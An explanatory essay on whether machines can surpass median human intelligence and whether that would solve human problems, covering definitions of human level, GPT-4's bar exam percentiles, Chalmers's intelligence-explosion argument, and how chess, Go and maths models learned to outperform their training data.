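# Can machine intelligence exceed the average human, and would that solve human problems?

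## The claim, and what "median human level" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take thought when people do them, such as playing chess or proving a theorem. Its most ambitious goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do the full range of human mental work. People who work towards AGI often expect a great deal from it. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for instance, researchers at Google DeepMind start from the hope that AGI could speed up science and help with some of the most urgent problems people face.

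Behind that hope there is usually an argument of this shape:

1. The ability of machines does not stop at the level of the average human.
2. More ability, applied to more problems, gives more solutions.
3. Therefore human problems will get solved faster.

The opening premise is only that no barrier keeps machines from exceeding the average human. It leaves open when they will do so and by how much. The premise about solutions is ambiguous because "more ability" can mean better thinkers or more of them, and a hospital that hires ten ordinary doctors gains something different from one that hires a single brilliant doctor. The conclusion then assumes that finding a solution solves the problem, but a vaccine solves very little if nobody receives it.

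Whether machine intelligence would solve human problems also depends a good deal on which humans it can outperform. The best specialists alive, often working in large teams, have failed to solve many of the problems that people most want solved. A machine could outperform the average adult by a wide margin and still be useless for solving them.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that machines would overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that machines able to learn from experience were a real possibility. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He argued only briefly for this, saying that the machines would not die and could talk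 to each other to sharpen their wits. He thought intellectuals who feared for their jobs would have plenty to do in trying to keep up. Turing did not promise that the machines would solve anyone's problems, and he ended the talk by saying he expected them to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) connected machine intelligence to solving human problems. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. This is about the strongest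 form of the claim that machines would solve our problems, because people would hand over all further inventing at once. But Good started from a machine already far above the cleverest person. Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" for a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

The comparison to an average human entered the debate much later, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described AGI in a 2023 magazine interview as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI* collected reactions, including one from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who found the comparison "a bit offensive".

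The phrase is also ambiguous. Altman's imagined coworker could learn to be a doctor or a very competent programmer, and the median adult is neither. He seems to have meant an ordinary person's capacity to learn a job, perhaps generously estimated, rather than an ordinary person's present performance. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI* reports that he expected AI to take over average services first while human experts stayed ahead in their fields. He also said that many people ten years earlier would have accepted GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, as an AGI, which suggests that people's standard for AGI rises as machines approach it.

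### Four yardsticks

Median human level means the performance of the person in the middle of a stated population on a stated task. Without the population and the task the phrase has no definite content. Four comparisons turn up again and again in this debate, often under the single label "human level":

- The median adult. On tasks that nearly everybody does, such as reading a public notice, this is a sensible standard. On specialised tasks it is close to no standard at all, because most adults have never learned to read an X-ray or draft a contract.
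- The median professional, meaning the middle person among those who do the task for a living. An employer deciding whether to use a machine will usually care about this one.
- The best individual. This is Good's standard, applied to every intellectual activity at once.
- Humanity working together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote of systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole".

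The gap between these standards varies with the task. In chess the last two are nearly the same, since a committee of grandmasters is probably not much stronger than its best member. For building an airliner they are very far apart, because no single person knows how to do it.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known formal scheme, Levels of AGI, in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the thresholds. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, meaning it does at least as well as half of them. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. "Emerging" is below these, and is the only level of general ability that systems of around 2024 had reached under the scheme.

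Outperforming half of "skilled adults" is much harder than outperforming half of all adults, so "Competent" is close to the median professional and well above the average person. The scheme has no level for humanity working together, unless "all humans" means a team rather than separate individuals.

The scheme rates breadth separately, as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a table that lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso but narrow, and Apple's Siri as Competent and narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel thought two values were too few and proposed five grades, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. Their objection seems fair, because a system that handles half of all office work is neither narrow nor general in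 any useful sense.

Other definitions compare machines with different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult", a standard between the median adult and the median professional. It scores systems against this standard from 0 to 100 per cent.

### One exam score and its percentiles

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the people it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the model scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers used across much of the United States. OpenAI put that score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

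Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, went looking for the source of the 90 and found that OpenAI had not documented one. The figure did agree with percentile charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. February is an odd month to choose, because most people who sit the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021 there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups, and separately for the two halves of the exam:

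| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90 | about 95 | about 69 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Those who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, but its percentile drops in the last row because that row leaves out people who failed. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6. On that curve, 62 per cent of first-timers score below GPT-4's 298, and 31 per cent score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every hundred first-timers, then, 69 pass, and 62 − 31 = 31 of those score lower than GPT-4, which is about 45 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 48, which is the table's figure for a score of 300.)

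The right row depends on the question. Martínez, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, favoured first-time test-takers for a general comparison and those who passed for a comparison with lawyers. The researchers behind the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

He also had doubts about the 298. The people who marked GPT-4's essays were lawyers, but they did not report using the official marking rubric or being trained as bar examiners. He replicated the multiple-choice score, but found that it varied with the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5 per cent when also given worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 70th and 95th percentiles among July test-takers. A claim about human level therefore also needs to specify how the testers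 set up the machine.

Percentiles are also limited by a test's maximum mark. In the technical report, GPT-4 earned the highest possible mark in Advanced Placement Biology, a school exam, and OpenAI recorded this as the 85th percentile because 15 per cent of the pupils who sit it also get the top mark. A test written for people can show that a machine has matched the best-prepared people, but it gives almost no information about how far the machine has surpassed them, because they already score at or near the maximum.

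### Three meanings of intelligence

So far "ability" has meant performance, which treats intelligence as the standard of work a system reaches across many tasks. The percentile schemes all rest on this definition. It is practical, and it fits the economic side of the argument, since a correct diagnosis is worth the same however the machine reached it. But someone has to choose the tasks, and the selection is nearly always weighted towards things that people do.

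In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that did not depend on people. They pointed out that an IQ score gives only a position within a group. That works badly for machines, whose performance may differ by many orders of magnitude and changes with each new generation of technology. They distilled a large collection of existing definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

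They then turned it into mathematics. An agent (anything that acts) exchanges signals with an environment. It sends actions and gets back observations together with a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. The agent's value in that environment is the total reward it can expect, which they cap at 1. To combine infinitely many environments into one figure, they give the simpler ones more weight:

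Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its value in environment μ, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The formula does not refer to human performance, so the average person is one agent among many on the scale. However, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The definition also does not cover which goals are worth achieving, so an agent that is very good at earning reward is intelligent by this measure whatever the reward is for.

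In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objected to using skill as a measure of intelligence. He argued that developers can raise a program's skill at a particular task by building in knowledge or adding training data. He imagined a program that only stores situations with suitable actions and, in a new situation, uses the action stored with the most similar one. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game but would still be unable to do anything else.

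His real example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills, over a stated range of tasks and allowing for how unfamiliar those tasks are. He designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the human in this comparison is an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, and warns that such a test may measure only a knack for one type of puzzle.

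The choice of definition affects the two premises differently. A machine that outperforms the median professional after reading more than any human could in a thousand lifetimes meets a definition based on performance, but may fail Chollet's measure. For many practical purposes this hardly matters, because a drug discovered by brute force still works. It matters more where there is little to learn from, as with unsolved problems, which have no worked answers to study.

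### If intelligence is many abilities

All of this is simpler if intelligence is one quantity, like height, but psychologists have argued for a century over whether it is. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, g. Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate primary abilities. The view that Legg and Hutter describe as popular combines the two, with g at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below it.

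Whichever view is right for people, it need not carry over to machines. Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so a set of sports tests would show a general fitness factor, yet a very fit person cannot survive on the surface of Venus. The correlation is a fact about how human bodies vary. Machines vary in other ways. Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion and could do nothing else. GPT-4 scored at the 86th percentile on one half of the bar exam and the 48th on the other, against the same July candidates. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using the psychologists' work.

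If a machine can be much better at some abilities than at others, there is no single day on which machines pass the average human. They pass in arithmetic at one time and in essay-writing at another, and any overall score depends on how someone weights each ability. Most serious human problems call for several abilities together, so a machine that is far beyond human level in most of them may still need people to supply the rest. Good's chain of self-improving machines also becomes less automatic. He could assume that his machine was good at designing machines because he had defined it as better than everyone at everything. A real system might be brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at deciding which design to try next, or the other way round. To deal with this unevenness, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a list of separate cognitive abilities, on each of which researchers would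 compare machines with people.

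## Why average human ability is not a natural ceiling

About half of any population performs at or above its median, so the median cannot be the most that a brain can do. The median describes a group, and it can change while the physical limits on brains stay the same. If every adult in a country took a good course in statistics, for example, the median score on a statistics test would rise. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a physical limit on machines fell exactly at the median ability of some chosen population.

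Average human ability is not a natural ceiling, because more capable people already exist. Whether anything could outperform the most capable people is a harder question, and it matters more for unsolved problems.

AI Impacts (2022), a project that researches the future of AI, argues that no single person can do every job, so no single brain proves that one machine could. If each brain had room for only one career, a machine that could follow every career would need far more storage and might cost far more. The whole human population is better proof, because for any task, somebody can do it as well as people can, for the cost of one person's labour.

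Something can be physically possible and still impossible to make. Ten minutes ago the water at Niagara Falls was in some exact arrangement, so that arrangement is possible, but nobody could recreate it on purpose. AI Impacts sees no sign that intelligence requires such an exact arrangement, and finds it somewhat encouraging that existing programs already do many human tasks at some level of performance.

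### What evolution had to work with

The main reason to expect that intelligence can exceed that of the best humans is that brains evolved under restrictions that engineers do not share. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain also has to run on food, and it uses about 20 watts, while a large data centre draws more than a million times as much. Neurons are slow, and they have to grow and repair themselves inside a living body.

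This means that evolution stopped where it did for reasons that have little to do with any limit on thinking. It does not prove that brains are far from the best possible design. A machine that needs a million times as much power as a brain is not well engineered, and one that outperformed a doctor at a thousand times the cost would not help many patients.

A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, in a discussion started by a user called DragonGod, took this further, arguing that our ancestors built civilisations almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as the cleverest of them could. People are therefore probably close to the least intelligent creatures capable of it, just as the first amphibian to crawl onto land was probably not very good at walking. The argument is neat but a bit too quick. People with more or less modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone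 farmed, so civilisation must have required more than brains.

Machines have other advantages that do not depend on better thinking. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, lists several, including work without breaks or sleep, extra memory and processors on demand, and code that is much faster to edit than DNA. Copying may be the most important. Each new surgeon takes many years to train, but a developer who has trained one capable program can run a second copy for the price of the computers.

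Copying increases the number of workers, however, without making them any better. A thousand copies of a mediocre doctor will all make the same mistakes. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

### Why fast circuits are not fast thoughts

Discussions of machine speed usually quote a comparison from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which AI Impacts repeats. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. The processor is therefore roughly ten million times faster, assuming a neuron fires about 200 times a second. Signals travel along nerves at a few hundred metres a second and through optical cables at up to 300 million, about a million times faster.

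In one cycle, a simple processor does about one small step, such as adding two numbers, whereas a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time. A processor's faster cycles therefore do not mean that a machine could think ten million times faster than a person. Hutter cites estimates that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. By this count, a processor that did one operation per cycle would be slower than a brain, taking about six days to two months to do what the brain does in a second.

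Real AI systems use many chips, each doing many thousands of operations per cycle, so the advantage can shift back to machines. But these numbers don't measure speed of thought, which depends on how many operations it takes to reach a given conclusion. A pocket calculator's circuits switch far faster than neurons fire, yet it cannot follow a conversation. Nobody knows how many operations the brain needs, or whether they are comparable to a computer's.

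Thinking faster may not be enough to make a mind more intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts a remark by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to argue that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might play a decent game, but concedes that this is speculation until someone can simulate such a dog. Walsh's argument seems stronger. Hutter adds that if a mind speeds up while the world around it does not, it will have more time to think about each observation but will get fewer observations in the same amount of thinking time.

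Even so, a machine of average ability that could do a year's reading in an afternoon would outperform the average person at any task where reading is the slow part.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an explicit argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject. His labels are unusual. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

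1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

The time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A critic can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or that some part of the mind is not mechanical. Chalmers mentions the second possibility but finds little evidence for it. He sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious, because he measures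 intelligence purely by behaviour.

The step from AI to AI+ matters most here, because it takes machines from the level of the average person to beyond that of the best one. It depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If developers reach AI by an extendible method, AI+ follows almost by definition. The argument therefore depends on whether the method will be extendible, and some methods are not. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same limit, since a perfect simulation of an average brain has average ability. Chalmers thought that machine learning, in which a program improves by training on data, probably was extendible, because developers could improve the learning algorithm or extend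 the training.

Walsh objects that learning algorithms often get stuck at some level on a task, and that no amount of adjustment improves them. Programs that learned to recognise speech did not get better at improving learning algorithms, and people had to work hard to make those improvements themselves. This is a good objection to the idea that machines will improve themselves. It is a weaker objection to extendibility, because Walsh also reports that the great advances in the years before 2016 came largely from larger data sets and deeper networks, which means that people were extending the method. GPT-4's improvement on its predecessor's bar exam score was another such extension, but it was below the level of the best lawyers and so cannot show that the method works above that level.

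For the third premise, Chalmers imagines a chain of machines in which each designs a more intelligent successor. The chain reaches superintelligence only if gains in intelligence keep bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent machines. He calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most promising target for an opponent. Suppose a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplying these together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …) gives about 1.21, so the chain could continue for ever without rising more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The machines would still exceed that starting point, so the claim that machines can pass the average human does not depend on the third premise.

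"Defeaters" has a narrow meaning in the argument. If the word covered anything at all that might stop superintelligence, the conclusion would be close to trivial. Chalmers limits it to things that keep people or machines from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems, and he lists three:

- Disasters, such as a nuclear war that destroys the industry behind computing.
- Disinclination, where people, or the machines themselves, do not want to build anything more intelligent.
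- Active prevention by legal, financial or military means.

He later adds shortages of resources such as energy or money. He considers a lack of will, or deliberate prevention, the most likely of all these to stop the process. An upper limit on intelligence would be different, because the ability to go further would not exist.

### Is the human range narrow?

According to a popular argument, a machine that reaches the level of the average adult will pass the best people almost at once. All human brains have nearly the same design, so the range from the slowest person to the cleverest must be a thin band on the scale of possible minds. A machine that has reached the bottom of that band should cross it very quickly.

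Katja Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, sets this argument out and then rejects it. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others can barely crawl. Someone building a first car from scratch concludes that once it can keep up with the slowest car in the yard, it will soon be as fast as the fastest. This is a mistake because the slow cars are rocket cars with something broken, such as a fuel tank, which an afternoon's work might fix. The home-made car has no rocket, and adding one might take two centuries.

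People may differ in the same way. Grace suggests that much of the variation in intelligence could come from harmful mutations, which keep arising as natural selection removes them. If so, people would vary about as much as they do no matter how hard it was to design a better brain, so the variation is very little evidence of that difficulty. In a cruder example, she notes that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living person's, yet machines passed the dead person's level of ability long ago without quickly reaching the living person's. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters. Grace agreed, and said her point was that brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes them work.

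Grace's reply shows that similarity between human brains doesn't imply that machines will cross the range of human ability quickly. The crossing could still be quick, and we can learn only from the historical record how long machines have taken on different tasks. Her reply also doesn't suggest a ceiling, and she thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely. If she is right about mutations, even the most capable person alive probably carries some faults, so the human design could do better than any human has done.

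### How close the limits might be

AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. People perform as well as possible on some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, but clearly not on many others. The project says it has not seen a careful analysis of the question.

Walsh accepts that there is no reason to put the limit of intelligence close to the human level, but sees equally little reason to put it far above. Complex systems can have limits that nobody would predict from their parts. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Yampolskiy counters that the limits could equally be so high that no machine would ever reach them.

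As claims about ignorance, these more or less cancel out. The evidence about pelvis size and the brain's power supply favours headroom above human ability, as do the narrow tasks where machines have already settled the question. In chess, the limit certainly lay above the best human player. This evidence supports some headroom but gives little indication of how much. Walsh does not really dispute that some exists. In 2016 he predicted that machines would reach superhuman intelligence in 30 or 40 years, but he disputed the idea that runaway exponential growth would follow.

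Physics sets undisputed limits on computing. No signal travels faster than light, so signals take longer to cross a larger machine. Light needs about a third of a microsecond to cross a warehouse-sized machine 100 metres long, during which a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second completes nearly 700 cycles. Other laws restrict how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do. Hutter judges that these limits leave enormous room for improvement over today's computers.

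According to *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute something that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows simple written rules with unlimited time and paper. It cannot determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever finish running, and neither can people working with pen and paper. These limits apply to humans and machines alike, so they give no reason to think that machines must stop at human ability.

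Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same mathematics. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any procedure that a computer can, so in a sense nothing lies above human intelligence. DragonGod defended a version of this on LessWrong, arguing that humans are "universal learners" who could grasp anything given long enough. Another commenter asked whether this was true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and at what score it became true. Others pointed to working memory, speed and the ability to do many things at once. DragonGod came to accept that a machine might do in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries, but still doubted that it could solve anything humans never would. That distinction matters little to a patient with an incurable disease, who would die long before human scientists found a cure.

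Scores on Legg and Hutter's intelligence formula cannot exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest score, but no real computer can run it, so real machines could keep getting closer to that score without reaching it. Nobody knows how far below it people are. Hutter considers the possibility that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, and writes, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

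### If there is no single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, thinks the discussion starts from a mistaken picture of intelligence as a single line from small animals to geniuses. Like a sound level in decibels, intelligence then seems easy to increase. On his website, The Technium, he concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

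Kelly is right that intelligence does not fall along a single line, as GPT-4's uneven exam results showed, but his conclusion is too strong. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day a few weeks before his essay, parodied this kind of reasoning by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Largeness might mean height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, the paper argued, and since nobody can say which, talk of larger-than-human machines must be meaningless. Yet an airliner is larger than a person by any of these measures. One thing can exceed another on every scale, however many scales there are. The parody does not show that machines will surpass humans on every mental scale, and Kelly may still turn out to be right about that.

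Chalmers had already revised his argument so that it doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence. It requires one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create programs that are better programmers still. It also requires other abilities to improve along with that one. If skill at programming goes together with skill at science, both will grow. This answers Kelly's complaint, but the argument now depends on which abilities go together, and Chalmers calls that an open question. He finds such a link easier to believe for calculation than for wisdom.

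The objection hardly applies to particular tasks. Saying that a program reads chest X-rays better than the median radiologist requires only a way to measure that one skill.

### How far above us, and how soon

These arguments make it very likely that machines can be more capable than the average person, and fairly likely that they can be more capable than the best person. But they don't establish a date, so people can accept every step and still disagree by a century about when such machines will matter. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

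These arguments also don't establish how far above the human average machines could go, partly because "twice as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Toby Ord (2026) illustrates this with chess ratings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo scale. But that scale is logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Both descriptions are valid, so a graph of machine intelligence can look like a gentle slope or an explosion depending on the units.

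Ord also separates several ceilings that people tend to run together. Each could stop a process in which AI helps to build better AI, and they lie at very different heights:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and could not predict some chaotic events.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star, and reaching others would take a very long time.
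- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network, the type of program behind current AI, may fall far short of what some other design could do with the same computing power.
- The training data may lack information that a system needs to learn certain skills, especially knowledge that people rarely put into words.
- The first system in the process may have faults of its own that stop progress before any of the other limits apply.

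The limits on perfect reasoning and on the energy of a star are too remote to matter when judging what AI might do about malaria, but a shortage of training data could matter much sooner. Most current systems learn largely from what people have written, which doesn't include anything that nobody has worked out yet.

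## How systems trained on human work can outperform people

Developers train a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, by adjusting it to predict the next word in human-written text as accurately as possible. One objection to the idea that such a program could outperform people is that a perfect imitation of human writing would contain the same mistakes and be no better than the original.

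The objection is provably correct in a simplified setting. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider several experts who answer the same questions, and a model that gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do. The model's expected score is the average of theirs. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the model's expected score is 60 per cent, and no amount of extra data will raise it above the best expert's.

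David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, make the practical version of the objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that imitating people "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" on many important topics.

The theorem applies only to a model that purely copies. Developers can also have a model average out people's mistakes or draw on knowledge scattered across many people, train it on results instead of examples, or let it work longer on each answer.

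### Cancelling independent errors

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, more often than any single judge. With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

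If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Voting also doesn't help when the judges all learned from the same faulty textbook, because they get the same questions wrong.

A language model can approximate a vote like this without anyone organising it. For each possible next word, it calculates a probability, which is roughly the share of people who would have written that word. A setting called temperature controls how the model then chooses. At a temperature of 1, it chooses each word as often as its probability suggests, which is imitation. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most probable word.

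A model can learn the right answer from people who mostly get it wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 40 per cent of weak chess players find the best move in a position and the other 60 per cent are spread evenly over ten blunders, each blunder has a share of only 6 per cent. A model trained on their moves and run at near-zero temperature then plays the best move every time.

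Zhang and colleagues tested this with real games. They trained small language models on records from a collection of about a billion 2023 games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model received only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models got the moves as text, without the rules, the players' ratings or any picture of the board. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

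At a temperature of 0.001, the models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500 (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the weaker one). The improvement came mainly from a small number of important positions. The low temperature raised the weaker model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits the idea of cancelled errors, since weak players often play reasonably until they make one terrible move.

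The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' moves were too similar, varying less in common positions than the moves of weaker players and so leaving fewer random errors to cancel. A player rated 1000 may be something like a 1500 player who often slips, but 1500 players also lack knowledge that 2000 players have. Because they all lack it, averaging their moves cannot supply it. The researchers warn that their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert.

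Silver and Sutton give an example of errors that everyone shares. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits in objects, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Even a vote among many contributors to the data would have produced the beliefs of their time, which people later corrected by doing experiments.

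### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a reward based on how well it turned out, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. Nobody has to know beforehand what a good answer looks like, as long as there is a verifier, which is anything that can reliably distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a laboratory test.

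The classic demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started by learning from thousands of human games and then improved by playing against themselves. DeepMind (2017), the company that built them, skipped the human games for AlphaGo Zero and gave it only the rules. It learned by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
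2. A search program uses those estimates to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search chose and the winner of the game.

The network in this cycle still learns by imitating, but the player it imitates is slightly stronger than itself. That player improves whenever the network does, so the network is not limited by a fixed human standard.

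AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. In three days it played 4.9 million games, and it overtook its predecessor after 36 hours, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) puts the older program at 3,739 on the Elo scale and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, at 5,185. That gap of 1,446 points means odds of about 4,000 to 1 in a single game.

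The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios's *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), thought the result suggested that reinforcement learning can do much better than relying on human expertise. The match alone doesn't quite establish that, because DeepMind had also changed the network's design. It does prove that superhuman play doesn't require human examples, at least in a game where a computer can judge millions of attempts perfectly and with very little computation.

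Mathematics problems with a known numerical answer share some of this convenience. The Chinese company DeepSeek used them to train a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each problem the model wrote 16 solutions, and a simple program compared each final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, the code was run on test cases. Nobody graded the reasoning for either kind of problem.

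Each solution then received a score relative to the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write solutions like the right ones and less likely to write solutions like the wrong ones.

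On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, the model's accuracy rose during training from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, far above the average human competitor's. The model also started to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do. When the developers next trained a version on thousands of examples written in a more human, conversational style, its accuracy on the same exam fell to 59.0 per cent, which they attribute to the small number of examples. After further training, the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent.

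Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, DeepSeek-R1-Zero began as a model trained on an enormous amount of human text, including a great deal of mathematics, and could already solve about one exam problem in six. Guo and colleagues think this earlier training allowed it to produce plausible solutions for the reward to select.

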